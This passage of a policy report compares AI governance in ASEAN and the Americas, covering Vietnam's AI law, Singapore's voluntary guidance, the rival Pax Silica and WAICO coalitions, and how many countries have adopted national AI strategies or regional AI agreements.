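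In Vietnam, companies classify their own systems, as they do under ASEAN's voluntary guide, but they must report a medium or high rating to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which gives officials a chance to dispute it. The provider of a high-risk system also has to manage its risks, document how it works, keep records, make sure people can oversee it, and have it assessed before anyone uses it. For some systems, an outside body must do the assessment. The duties for medium-risk systems are mainly about disclosure. People must be able to tell that a chatbot is a machine, and realistic fake images, audio and video need a label.

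Vietnam's rules also apply to foreign providers of high-risk systems, which need a contact point in the country and, if the system requires certification, a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. A software company in Manila would have to meet the same requirements as one in California, unless DEFA's text exempts it. In *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, an article for ISEAS's website Fulcrum, Kashyap (2026) accepts that a foreign company that ignores these rules may be hard to reach, but argues that the regulator can instead hold the Vietnamese bank or hospital that chose the system responsible for checking it.

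Systems already in use on 1 March 2026 have 12 months to comply (until 1 March 2027), or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance (until 1 September 2027). DEFA will probably take effect between those deadlines. Hospitals and banks may need the extra time to adapt systems they depend on, but it delays the law's protection for patients and borrowers in fields where a bad decision can do some of the worst damage. The grace periods don't cover systems introduced after the law took effect.

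Vietnam's government kept to the start date for its AI law despite a request from industry to delay it by 18 months. Kashyap reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, made the request two days before that date so that companies would have time to prepare.

The request had some basis, since companies had less than three months between the law's passage and its start. The EU has also deferred some deadlines in its AI Act because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. But as Kashyap points out, a delay postpones only the duties specific to AI. A bank must still obey consumer and data protection law, and it can test its systems in the meantime. He would let governments grant extra time if institutions using AI had to obtain their suppliers' test results and take responsibility when a system fails.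 This is a sensible compromise, because a bank can ask its supplier for test results long before a government has finished writing technical standards.

The law also aims to develop Vietnam's AI industry. It provides for a national AI development fund and a "sandbox" where companies can try out new systems under supervision. The prime minister must review the country's AI strategy at least every three years, or sooner if the market or the technology changes significantly.

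### Singapore's voluntary approach

Singapore has no general AI law. Its government publishes frameworks for responsible AI, backs a testing toolkit called AI Verify, and has an AI Safety Institute whose work includes technical testing and research. According to the OECD, Singapore has also committed to spend more than $1 billion over five years on developing its AI industry and research.

Voluntary guidance can still put pressure on companies that a regulator already supervises. In 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which licenses banks, reviewed how some of them managed AI and published good practices. A bank that follows them knows what its AI systems do, tests them before and after they go live, and asks suppliers to report changes to a model. The authority can't fine a bank for departing from the guidance, but Kashyap explains that its inspections can assess how closely each bank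 follows the practices, and that it can examine some banks more closely as a result.

Someone applying for a bank loan may get similar protection in Singapore and Vietnam. The two countries differ more in industries without a strong regulator. If a recruitment firm in Singapore uses a program to reject job applicants, no authority inspects its software as the monetary authority inspects a bank's. In Vietnam, the AI law would apply to both the recruiter's program and the bank's, and if the recruiter's program counted as high-risk, its provider would have to document and assess it.

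Singapore can rely on guidance partly because it has the experts to make it useful. It has 3.5 AI professionals per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.5 in Malaysia and about 0.2 in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, according to figures the OECD cites. A government with few specialists may find it easier to prohibit or require something by law than to judge whether each company's tests are good enough. But enforcing a law like Vietnam's also takes specialists.

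### The members still writing their rules

Malaysia is the closest to following Vietnam. It has voluntary national guidelines on AI ethics and a National AI Office, set up in 2024 to coordinate policy. On 5 October 2026, its digital minister told parliament that the government would introduce an AI Governance Bill early in 2027. He described it as a framework for all sectors that would complement each sector's existing laws. The bill is not yet public, so it is unclear whether Malaysia will copy Vietnam's risk classes or choose lighter rules.

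Indonesia has chosen to govern AI through presidential regulations, which do not need a vote in parliament. In September 2026 two of them, one on an AI roadmap and one on AI ethics, were awaiting President Prabowo Subianto's signature. Indonesia's banking regulator has already issued guidance on AI, so Indonesian banks, like Singapore's, have advice from their supervisor before the country has general rules.

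Thailand and the Philippines were further behind when the OECD reviewed the region in December 2025. Thailand was considering draft principles for an AI law that would regulate systems according to risk, as Vietnam does, and create an AI governance centre. In the meantime it relied on voluntary guidelines. The Philippines had a strategy and several bills, including proposals for a national AI authority and measures on data privacy and job losses, but no general framework for governing AI. Either country may have made progress since then.

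Of the smaller and poorer members, Brunei has a voluntary guide that follows ASEAN's. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar were still working on national strategies at the end of 2025. They have more basic problems than classifying high-risk AI. Cambodia acknowledged in its draft strategy that it lacked data, computing power and trained people.

These differences matter to a company that sells the same product across the region. A Malaysian firm that makes software for reading X-rays would probably have to treat it as high-risk in Vietnam and meet the AI law's requirements. In Singapore, the firm would follow health regulations and voluntary advice on AI. In Malaysia, it can't yet tell what the new bill will require. DEFA doesn't appear to settle these differences, because the available evidence suggests that its AI provision is a promise to cooperate.

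### Barriers to trade in AI

AI products also depend on data, equipment, services and specialists that often come from abroad. The OECD compared how much ten ASEAN members (all except Timor-Leste) restrict each of these. The table groups the ten countries by some of the OECD's findings.

| Members | Rules on sending data abroad | Barriers to foreign computer services | Barriers to foreign AI specialists |
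|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Philippines, Singapore | Free flow with safeguards | Lowest | Lower |
| Thailand | Free flow with safeguards | Middle | Lower |
| Indonesia, Vietnam | Restrictive | Middle | Lower |
| Brunei | Restrictive | Middle | High |
| Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar | No rules yet | Highest | Highest |

The labels compare members with one another, and most members are less open to foreign specialists than the average OECD country. The OECD scores restrictions on trade in services from 0, fully open, to 1, fully closed. The average for computer services in 2024 was 0.26 in ASEAN and 0.18 in the OECD. In telecommunications, the gap was much wider, at 0.45 to 0.17, and Vietnam was the most restrictive member. An AI service that runs on distant servers is of little use over a slow or expensive connection, so restrictions on telecommunications companies can hold back AI.

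Governments can restrict the movement of specialists by asking employers to prove that no local worker can do the job, making applications slow and complicated, or allowing only short stays. ASEAN has had an agreement on temporary business travel and postings since 2012, but countries made different commitments and visa standards still vary. Laos, Myanmar and Cambodia keep the highest barriers even though they are among the members most in need of foreign expertise. For example, a hospital in Vientiane that buys a diagnostic system may struggle to bring in an engineer to install it.

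The OECD finds that Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand let data leave the country if it remains suitably protected. Brunei, Indonesia and Vietnam are more restrictive and decide in a more ad hoc way. Vietnam therefore has both the region's most developed AI law and some of its tighter controls on data. A foreign developer that meets every requirement of the AI law may still have trouble getting Vietnamese training data out of the country.

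The OECD says Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar have yet to adopt regulation on cross-border data flows. This slightly overstates the gap in Laos, which passed a law on electronic data protection in 2017. Timor-Leste's constitution protects personal data, but the country had no general data protection law when it joined ASEAN.

If Cambodian law doesn't protect personal data, officials are unlikely to stop AI companies from exporting it, but a Thai hospital may be unwilling to send patients' records to Phnom Penh. Cambodians also have little legal recourse if their own records end up in a foreign model.

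Tariffs are a smaller obstacle for most members. In 2022, ASEAN tariffs on goods used for AI, such as computers and chipmaking materials, averaged about 3.6%, below the world average of 5.3%. Singapore and Brunei charged almost nothing, while Cambodia charged more than 10% on average, a rate that would add over $3,000 to the cost of a $30,000 server. techUK expects DEFA to ban customs duties on electronic transmissions, but the ban would not reduce these tariffs because they apply to physical goods.

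The OECD saw DEFA as an opportunity to reduce some of these barriers. For many members, it was the first trade negotiation to include AI. By September 2025, Singapore was the only member that had signed trade agreements with AI provisions. It had signed five, and all their AI provisions were "soft", meaning the other parties can't enforce them.

### Pax Silica and WAICO

Singapore and the Philippines were the only Southeast Asian countries in Pax Silica as of its June 2026 summit. Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that want to secure the supply chains for AI, including critical minerals, energy, chips and data centres. Singapore was one of the seven countries that signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The Philippines signed in April 2026 as the thirteenth member, according to Bernama. By August the group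 had 25 signatories. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), called the declaration non-binding.

The Philippines and Singapore had different reasons to join. Simanjuntak (2026), writing for the Asia Society Policy Institute, considers joining an easy political choice for the Philippines, which already relies on the United States for security. In a 2026 survey by ISEAS, 76.8% of Philippine respondents said they would choose the United States over China if forced to pick. The Philippines also gets a 4,000-acre economic zone on Luzon, planned as an industrial hub for AI. In Singapore, 66.3% of respondents chose China, up from 47.1% a year earlier. Simanjuntak concludes that Singapore signed to balance its trade with China against its military ties with the United States. ISEAS polls people who follow regional affairs, so the figures are better evidence of what officials and business leaders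 think than of public opinion.

The Philippines may not gain much from Pax Silica. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the initiative could help the country win US-led investment ahead of its neighbours, but the opportunity might not last. In June, protesters in Manila objected to the economic zone and accused foreign corporations of seeking the country's minerals. CNA's *Questions emerge over how Pax Silica initiative can benefit the Philippines* (2026) shows that doubts remained in October, although officials and industry leaders presented the project as a major investment.

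China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that twelve are Asian, ten are African, and the rest include Russia, Brazil and Venezuela. WAICO's stated aims of promoting international cooperation on AI and making the technology beneficial, safe and fair are so general that almost any government could accept them.

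Xinhua names Indonesia and Laos among the founders, and Cambodia's state news agency confirms that Cambodia signed too. Other reports from July listed Malaysia and Myanmar, which would make five of ASEAN's 11 members. Those two are less certain because Xinhua's partial list of founders included neither.

Indonesia hopes that membership of WAICO will strengthen its governance of AI and bring investment in its digital economy, according to Shangbao Indonesia's *中国成立世界人工智能合作组织 印尼等29个国家成为创始国* (2026). The agreement makes WAICO an independent organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai, so the newspaper overstates the connection to the United Nations when it describes WAICO as established within the UN's framework. The UN's Secretary-General did attend the signing, and the founders promised to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter.

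According to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Joins New World AI Alliance* (2026), Cambodia joined to support its digital transformation and widen international cooperation. Laos had already started a project with China to develop its first large-scale AI system.

A country can join WAICO and still work with the United States. Cambodia signed a trade agreement with Washington in October 2025, as Malaysia did, and Indonesia signed one in February 2026. All three agreements cover critical minerals. Simanjuntak argues that such deals bring much of what Pax Silica offers, including investment and access to the American market, without formal alignment.

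### The May meetings and the draft letter

The United States and China have also both dealt with ASEAN as a group. On 20 May 2026 in Singapore, Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, hosted the first US-ASEAN meeting of ministers on AI. ASEAN's digital ministers, an ASEAN deputy secretary-general and American companies took part, according to VietnamPlus (2026). Helberg presented Pax Silica, and the participants discussed research, small firms and how a US programme for exporting AI could support ASEAN members' policies. Vietnam's minister proposed three priorities of his own, according to *Viet Nam proposes three priorities to advance ASEAN-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026), published by the country's Ministry of Science and Technology.

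The participants held a discussion and produced a list of opportunities, but announced no agreement or funding. The offer to support members' AI policies may be the meeting's most important result. If American officials and companies help a government write its first AI rules, those rules are likely to suit American products.

Four days later, China opened a China-ASEAN centre for AI industry and innovation in Beijing. ASEAN's Secretary-General spoke at the ceremony, according to SESEC's *New China-ASEAN AI Cooperation Mechanism Launched in Beijing*. ASEAN as an organisation was therefore still willing to work with both powers, regardless of what its members had signed.

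*US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026), published by Reuters on 14 August, described a draft State Department letter warning partners that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and a competing initiative. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft read. It did not mention China by name, but an American official confirmed that it was directed at China. The immediate cause was Kazakhstan's membership of both groups, as no other country was then known to have joined both.

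The State Department addressed the letter to the 35 countries that had signed its AI Opportunity Statement in June. These include members of Pax Silica and other governments that want to cooperate with Washington on AI. Martina could not find out when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first. There is no public sign that the department has sent it.

If the letter goes out in that form, it will affect ASEAN members differently. Singapore and the Philippines would lose the option of joining WAICO, though neither has shown much interest in it. Indonesia, Cambodia and Laos would have to leave WAICO before they could join Pax Silica. Countries that have joined neither would have good reason to delay, because signing one agreement would rule out the other.

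### Does the division weaken common rules?

Many governments in the region think they gain by dealing with both the United States and China. Malaysia is the clearest example. Its prime minister said in November that every country, whatever its size, has the right to set its own course (Nizam, 2026, *Malaysia kekal ambil sikap berkecuali*). He was speaking about foreign policy in general, but The Star's *Pax Silica* (2026) describes the same determination to stay neutral while the rivalry between the two powers intensifies.

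Events in 2026 supported this view by showing why a country is safer with both American and Chinese suppliers than with only one. In June the US government suddenly restricted foreign access to Fable and Mythos 5, then the most advanced models of the American developer Anthropic, on national security grounds. It later reversed the decision, but a bank or ministry that had built its services on one of these models could have lost those services without warning. China promotes its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as an alternative. But Martina reports that Beijing is also considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models.

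The opposing view is that a divided ASEAN can't write strong common rules or bargain well. *Beyond the Matrix*, a 2025 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington (not the Jakarta think tank with the same initials), warns that uneven oversight invites regulatory arbitrage, where companies or governments do in a loosely regulated country what stricter rules would prevent elsewhere. It cites a Wall Street Journal investigation into Chinese engineers who carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia and used data centres there to train AI models on American chips that US rules kept out of China.

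The case shows that outsiders use gaps between countries' rules, but it is weak evidence that ASEAN needs common rules on AI. The engineers were getting around American export controls, and an ASEAN rule on testing AI systems for bias or labelling fake videos would not have stopped them. A common rule on who may rent computing power might have, but members that want both Chinese and American customers for their data centres would be unlikely to accept it.

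Membership of the coalitions may also affect what governments will agree to. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the June statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Singapore and the Philippines probably signed it, since it could not have reached 35 signatures without most members of Pax Silica. If they did, either could cite the statement as a reason to refuse a strict ASEAN rule, which would need consensus. But Singapore preferred voluntary guidance long before Pax Silica existed, so the statement may have barely changed its position.

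Members' choices of coalition don't match their approaches to AI law either. Vietnam has the strictest AI law in the region and is not known to have joined either group. Indonesia and Laos both signed up to WAICO, although Indonesia has had a national AI strategy since 2020 and Laos was still drafting its first at the end of 2025. Even without the two powers' coalitions, Malaysia would still have to decide what to put in its bill, and Laos would still need people to enforce an AI law.

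All 11 members also signed DEFA in November, four months after at least three of them had joined WAICO. The Jakarta Post's *Trade war, Pax Silica in focus at ASEAN summit* (2026) shows that the rivalry was by then hard to avoid. The signing is good evidence that ASEAN members can agree on trade even when they belong to rival groups. It is weaker evidence that they can agree on AI, since governments can promise to cooperate without choosing between American and Chinese technology.

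A serious conflict would arise if one of the coalitions began to set binding conditions. Martina describes export controls as one of Pax Silica's aims. If the Philippines had to keep Chinese-linked customers out of data centres in its new economic zone, a Laotian company that used a Chinese model might be unable to rent computers there. The Philippines could defend the exclusion under DEFA's national security exception. Such a dispute would damage a common digital market more than the present differences between declarations do.

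Simanjuntak suggests ASEAN could instead use DEFA's common standards to negotiate with Washington as a bloc. It could ask for mineral processing plants as well as mines, for technology transfer, and for advance notice before the United States restricts access to a model. She considers this unlikely. Several members made their own minerals deals before signing DEFA, and Indonesia and the Philippines, which have most of the minerals, have the most to gain from bargaining alone. Advance notice would be the easiest of the three demands for members to make together, because a hospital that depends on an American model needs the warning as much in Phnom Penh as in Singapore.

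## Do most countries in the Americas lack a national AI strategy?

Most of the 35 countries in the Americas probably lack a national AI strategy that their government has adopted. But at least 19 have one or are writing one, and the nine that clearly have one contain about two thirds of the region's people. Five or six of ASEAN's 11 members have a strategy by the same strict test. There is little evidence in either region that a strategy by itself changes how much a country invests in AI or how many people use it.

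### Strategies, drafts and abandoned plans

A national AI strategy usually sets aims, such as training more specialists or bringing AI into hospitals, and names a ministry to lead the work. Laws that regulate AI and ethics guides for companies are not national strategies.

Many governments have only a draft strategy, which no agency has to act on and a new minister can shelve. Peru's government published a draft in 2021 and had not adopted a strategy four years later.

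Governments also abandon finished plans. Mexico published an AI strategy in March 2018, and the next government dropped it after taking office that December. Argentina published a national AI plan in 2019, in the last months of Mauricio Macri's presidency, and his successor did little with it. Whether these two countries have a strategy depends on whether you count published plans that their governments are not following.

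### The count in the Americas

The most recent survey of the region is the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), which the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC) produces with CENIA, Chile's national AI research centre. The 2026 edition, released on 20 October, covers 20 countries. The previous edition covered 19, and *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) has a sheet on each. The new edition adds Trinidad and Tobago, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026).

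ECLAC and CENIA found that 17 of the 20 countries (85%) have a national AI strategy "in force or in development", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Latin America and the Caribbean urged to take ownership of artificial intelligence* (2026). That figure combines finished strategies and drafts, so it doesn't show how many countries have adopted one. According to governments' own documents, seven of the 20 had clearly adopted a strategy by early 2025, as had Canada and the United States, which ILIA doesn't rank.

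| Position in late 2026 | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted strategy | Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Dominican Republic, United States, Uruguay | 9 |
| Ten have a strategy in development or newly in force; three have neither | Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Panama, Paraguay, Peru, Trinidad and Tobago, Venezuela | 13 |
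| No adopted strategy known | Antigua and Barbuda, Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Dominica, Grenada, Guyana, Haiti, Nicaragua, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname | 13 |

The nine strategies vary in age. Canada's dates from 2017 and was the first in the world. Chile adopted its policy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. Brazil published its strategy in 2021 and added a four-year investment plan in 2024. Colombia replaced its 2019 policy in February 2025. The Dominican Republic adopted its strategy in 2023, and Costa Rica, Cuba and Uruguay followed in 2024. The current US strategy, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, contains more than 90 federal measures.

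Most countries in the Americas probably have no national AI strategy, provided that drafts don't count. Nine of the 35 clearly have an adopted strategy, and a majority would be 18. To reach that, nine of the ten uncertain countries in the second row would need to have finished theirs, or some of the small Caribbean states would have to make up the difference. That is unlikely, because writing a strategy often takes several years and some of these governments had barely started in 2025.

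If drafts count, most countries in the Americas have a national AI strategy. The 17 countries with a strategy or draft in the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), plus Canada and the United States, make at least 19 of 35, or 54%. The share would be higher if any small Caribbean states not counted here have drafts.

Press coverage of ILIA can give a more optimistic impression. TeleSemana's *¿Sabías de la paradoja de la IA en América Latina?* (2026), the introduction to a podcast on the index, says most countries have established strategies. This may be true of the 20 countries in ILIA, since seven have finished strategies and four more would make a majority. But even with those four, only 13 of the 35 countries in the Americas would have one.

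On 2 December 2026, Latin American and Caribbean countries also adopted a shared digital and AI agenda called eLAC2028, according to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026). The agenda is regional, so it doesn't change how many of these countries have a national AI strategy.

### Small states

Eleven of the 35 countries in the Americas have fewer than a million people each. All are in or around the Caribbean, and none is known to have adopted an AI strategy. Together they have well under 1% of the population of the Americas.

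Whether to include very small states depends on the purpose of the count. Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 47,000 inhabitants. Its government may sensibly put a few pages on AI in a general digital plan, or rely on advice from a regional body, instead of writing a separate strategy. A count that gives it the same weight as Brazil is a poor measure of how prepared the region is. But a small state's public services can also buy faulty AI systems, and its government has fewer staff to detect the faults.

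Without those eleven, 24 countries remain. At least nine of them, or 38%, have an adopted strategy, so the strict version of the claim still holds, but by a smaller margin. Four more adoptions among the ten uncertain countries would overturn it. If drafts count, at least 19 of the 24, or 79%, have a strategy or are working on one.

Most people in the Americas live in a country with a national AI strategy, even though most countries there don't have one. The nine countries with adopted strategies have about 700 million of the region's roughly 1.05 billion people. Mexico, with some 130 million, is the most populous country without a clearly adopted strategy.

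### Cullen International's opposite finding

Cullen International, a company that tracks regulation for businesses, found in 2025 that most countries in the Americas "have adopted or are discussing broad strategies or regulations" on AI, which seems to contradict the claim.

That wording covers any government that has adopted, or is discussing, either an AI strategy or AI regulation. Colombia qualified because it had a strategy and its government had just introduced a broad AI bill. Brazil also had a strategy and a bill before its Congress. But a country with a bill and no strategy would qualify too. El Salvador's 2025 law to promote AI would be enough for Cullen's count even if the government never wrote a strategy.

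Cullen's finding is therefore compatible with the strict count. If half the governments in a region have only drafts and bills, most of them are discussing AI policy and most lack an adopted strategy. Cullen's broader test is better for a company that wants to know where new rules might come from. Answering the narrower question of whether governments have plans would require separate figures for each of the four situations.

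### The same count in ASEAN

A 2025 paper from the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA), a policy institute in Jakarta, found explicit national AI strategies in only six ASEAN members. Government documents also point to six at that time: Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam.

Singapore published its first national AI strategy in 2019 and a second in 2023. Indonesia followed in 2020. The Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach* counts Indonesia's strategy among the different national approaches that ASEAN's voluntary rules have allowed. Vietnam's strategy dates from 2021 and runs to 2030. Thailand's cabinet approved a plan for 2022 to 2027, and the Philippines revised its 2021 roadmap in 2024.

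Malaysia's place on the list is less certain because its AI roadmap, which covered 2021 to 2025, has expired. The National AI Office was assigned to prepare a plan for the years to 2030, but until the government adopts one, Malaysia belongs with the countries that are still drafting. On this stricter count, only five of ASEAN's 11 members would have a national AI strategy, so most would lack one, as in the Americas.

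Of the other members, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar were still drafting strategies at the end of 2025, Brunei had only its voluntary guide, and Timor-Leste had a general digital plan. If Cambodia has since adopted its strategy, that would make up for the loss of Malaysia's.

The number of ASEAN countries with a national AI strategy also depends on what counts as a strategy. In September 2025 NBR, an American research institute that studies Asia, described members as relying on ethical guidelines, governance frameworks, national roadmaps and readiness assessments. Of these, only a roadmap is clearly a plan for developing and using AI. A readiness assessment measures how prepared a country is, often before it writes a strategy. If such documents counted as strategies, nearly every ASEAN member would have one.

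| Test | Americas | ASEAN |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted strategy, all countries | At least 9 of 35 | At least 5 of 11 |
| Adopted or in development, all countries | At least 19 of 35 | At least 9 of 11 |
| Adopted strategy, countries with over a million people | At least 9 of 24 | At least 5 of 10 |
| Adopted or in development, countries with over a million people | At least 19 of 24 | At least 9 of 10 |

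ASEAN is ahead on every test, but the size of its lead depends heavily on whether small states are included. Counting draft strategies, ASEAN leads by 28 percentage points across all countries and by 11 points among those with over a million people. Leaving out small states helps the Americas more because eleven of its countries have fewer than a million people, compared with only Brunei in ASEAN.

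ASEAN also leads in the share of people living in countries with a current AI strategy. The five members that have one are home to more than 80% of the bloc's population, and counting Malaysia would raise that to almost 90%. The share in the Americas is two thirds. Mexico and Argentina, which both had plans in the past, account for most of the difference.

### Plans without money

A national AI strategy has an effect only if an agency has the authority and money to carry it out, and in Latin America the money is usually missing. The Jamaica Gleaner reports that 15 of the 20 countries in ILIA 2026 have an institution formally responsible for AI, but only Brazil and Colombia have explicitly allocated budgets within their national frameworks. Since 17 of the countries have a strategy or are writing one, at least two of those have no institution formally responsible for AI.

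ECLAC and CENIA list the implementation of national strategies as one of the region's three largest gaps, along with computing capacity and companies' use of AI. They also warn that strategies are advancing faster than the funding for them, according to *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* (Corvalán, 2026).

Even the two funded strategies differ greatly in size. Brazil announced 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) over four years, while Colombia's policy comes with 479 billion pesos (a little over $100 million) up to 2030. That is roughly $20 per Brazilian and $2 per Colombian. Brazil's budget could pay for a large public supercomputer and research grants, while Colombia's is closer to the cost of training courses, pilot projects and the staff to run them.

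A strategy without its own budget can still be carried out, because governments can pay for AI in other ways. Chile isn't one of the two countries with an explicit allocation, but its science agency helps to fund CENIA. Such money is less secure, though, because a ministry that funds AI from its ordinary budget each year can easily cut that funding when something more urgent comes up.

### Do strategies change anything?

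There is little research on this question. A good test would compare similar countries before and after one of them adopted a strategy, but the countries that adopt strategies first tend to already be richer and better governed, so they would probably have attracted more AI investment anyway.

Countries with a national AI strategy don't always score higher in ILIA 2026 than countries without one. TeleSemana reports that Chile leads with 71.4 points, followed by Brazil (68.4), Uruguay (67), Colombia (56.8) and Costa Rica (56). All five have adopted a strategy. Argentina comes next with 55.6 points, although it abandoned its plan years ago. Cuba adopted a strategy in 2024 but scores below 35, in the same group as Bolivia, Honduras and Venezuela.

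The ranking also gives countries points for publishing a strategy, even if they have not yet trained any engineers. ECLAC and CENIA score countries on conditions such as infrastructure and talent; on research, development and adoption; and on governance, which includes having a strategy. CENIA is Chilean and Chile has come first in all four editions, which is another reason to trust the underlying figures more than the order of the countries.

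The same problem affects a ranking that people often quote about ASEAN. CSIS, the Washington think tank, notes that Singapore ranks 2nd globally for government AI readiness, Laos 137th and Myanmar 143rd. But the ranking's compilers give credit for having a strategy, and Singapore has one while the other two did not. Singapore is also far richer, so it would rank high in any case.

#### Investment

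Latin America and the Caribbean receive 1.12% of the world's investment in AI but account for 14% of visits to AI tools, according to ILIA 2025 figures in ABC Color's *Avance de la IA impulsa debate sobre soberanía digital* (2026). The region has about 8% of the world's population, so its people visit AI tools more often than the world average.

This is weak evidence against national strategies, because a few American companies dominate AI investment and almost every other region has a small share. It does suggest that the existing strategies have not yet attracted much capital. Most are only a few years old, so some effects could still appear.

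Brazil has 92% of the region's computing capacity for AI, but Germany has 29 times as much as Brazil. Brazil probably leads its neighbours more because of its large economy and existing data centres than because of its strategy, since its big investment plan dates only from 2024. If the plan works, the first clear sign should be a smaller gap with countries such as Germany.

Governments without a national AI strategy can also try to attract investors. Cullen International found that Argentina and Colombia were the only countries in the Americas offering tax incentives to AI developers. Of the two, only Colombia had a current strategy.

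#### Skills

Progress on education is clearer. According to TeleSemana, 65% of the countries in ILIA 2026 have at least one research centre specialising in AI, up seven percentage points from the previous edition. Eleven of the 20 countries have added AI to school curricula, all 20 offer master's degrees in AI, and 14 offer doctorates.

All 20 countries have these master's degrees, including the three whose governments are not drafting a strategy, so universities evidently start such courses without waiting for one. A strategy could prompt changes to school curricula, though, because a ministry usually controls them. ILIA's published totals don't show whether most of the 11 countries that changed their curricula have adopted a strategy.

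Canada is the best example of a strategy that built skills. In 2017 its government gave C$125 million to a research organisation, CIFAR, which used it to support three AI institutes and to recruit and keep leading researchers. The plan had a budget, a body in charge and a narrow aim. But Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, three of the field's best-known scientists, were already working in Canada, so the money went to an unusually strong group. A country that copied the strategy without such researchers could expect smaller gains.

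#### Use by companies

Across the countries in ILIA 2026, 27.6% of large companies use AI, compared with 12.8% of medium-sized companies and 6.8% of small ones. El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) cites the 6.8% figure and the missing budgets as signs of the region's inequalities.

A bakery or small workshop is unlikely to start using AI because a ministry has published a plan. It needs a tool that saves money and somebody who can set it up. A strategy could help if it came with a budget for advice or training. Uruguay has a strategy and the highest adoption among companies of all three sizes, but it also has fast internet almost everywhere and long experience of digital government. Those advantages came first and may explain most of its lead.

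Statistics Canada found that about 12% of Canadian businesses were using AI to produce goods or deliver services in the second quarter of 2025, eight years after the country's national AI strategy began. The strategy had concentrated on research, and progress in laboratories did not quickly reach most companies.

#### The case for having one anyway

Fulcrum's *What Is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia* warns that ASEAN countries without an overarching strategy may be less competitive than their neighbours. This is plausible, because without a plan, the health ministry might buy one AI system, the tax office might buy another that can't exchange data with it, and the education ministry might not train anyone to run them. A strategy can get these agencies to agree on priorities, and it gives foreign donors and companies one office to contact.

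Those benefits come from coordination, which does not require a published strategy and does not always follow from one. ILIA 2026 offers more evidence of governments publishing strategies without coordinating than of governments coordinating without a strategy. The number of strategies is therefore a fair measure of how many governments have set out what they want from AI, but a poor measure of how many are getting it. The number of strategies with a budget, which is two in Latin America and the Caribbean, would be a more informative measure of that.

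## Do the Americas have a regional agreement on AI?

The Americas have no binding regional agreement on AI, and no AI arrangement is known to include all 35 countries. In 2026 groups of countries approved several non-binding texts, including a roadmap on ethical AI and an alliance to build AI systems together. Some American countries also have binding digital trade rules, which may be stricter than DEFA's but barely cover AI.

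### The Santo Domingo roadmap

Ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean met in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026 and approved a regional roadmap on AI ethics for 2026 and 2027. Twenty countries agreed to it, according to SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and CAF, a regional development bank, supported the meeting.

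The roadmap is not legally binding, but it sets specific tasks and gives governments 12 months to complete them. OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) lists a regional group of specialists on AI and disinformation, a playbook for rapid responses, an open online course on gender and AI, and a regional standard for data infrastructure. A permanent working group will monitor progress, and ministers will meet every year to review it. The Latin American plan is firmer, as written, than ASEAN's 2025 guide on generative AI, which sets no deadlines and makes nobody responsible for carrying it out.

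Progress has been slow, though. The ministers first met in Santiago in 2023. At their second meeting, they adopted the *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024), which set five priorities: governance and regulation, talent and the future of work, vulnerable groups, the environment, and infrastructure. The 2026 roadmap has the same five priorities, but the OECD describes it as a shift from planning to implementation. This suggests that the first roadmap, for 2024 and 2025, produced mainly plans and guidance.

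The roadmap has no published budget. CAF intends to spend more than $12 billion over five years on projects with a significant digital component, according to News Millenium's *CAF convoca a América Latina y el Caribe a definir su papel* (2026), but it has not tied that money to the roadmap. Most of the listed tasks are cheap enough for ministries to do with existing staff. Infrastructure is the expensive priority, and the roadmap includes only a standard, studies and workshops for it.

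### The Caribbean framework

The Caribbean is at an earlier stage. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union, an intergovernmental body in Trinidad with about 20 member states and territories, held the first Caribbean Artificial Intelligence Forum in July 2026. Its deputy secretary-general, Nigel Cassimire, called for standards that "fit our scale", ways to keep skilled people in the region, and financing to help pilot projects grow, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026).

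At the forum, a Caribbean AI task force launched a report with recommendations for regional policy. No government is known to have adopted them, so the framework has no members, budget or start date.

Countries in the region have good reason to work together. None of the eleven smallest countries in the Americas is known to have a national AI strategy, and few could afford their own team to test the AI systems that their hospitals or tax offices buy. Craig Ramlal, who chairs the task force, argued that the islands' markets are small individually but large enough together to support common policies. Five eastern Caribbean states already set a precedent by sharing a telecommunications authority.

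### The Asunción Resolution

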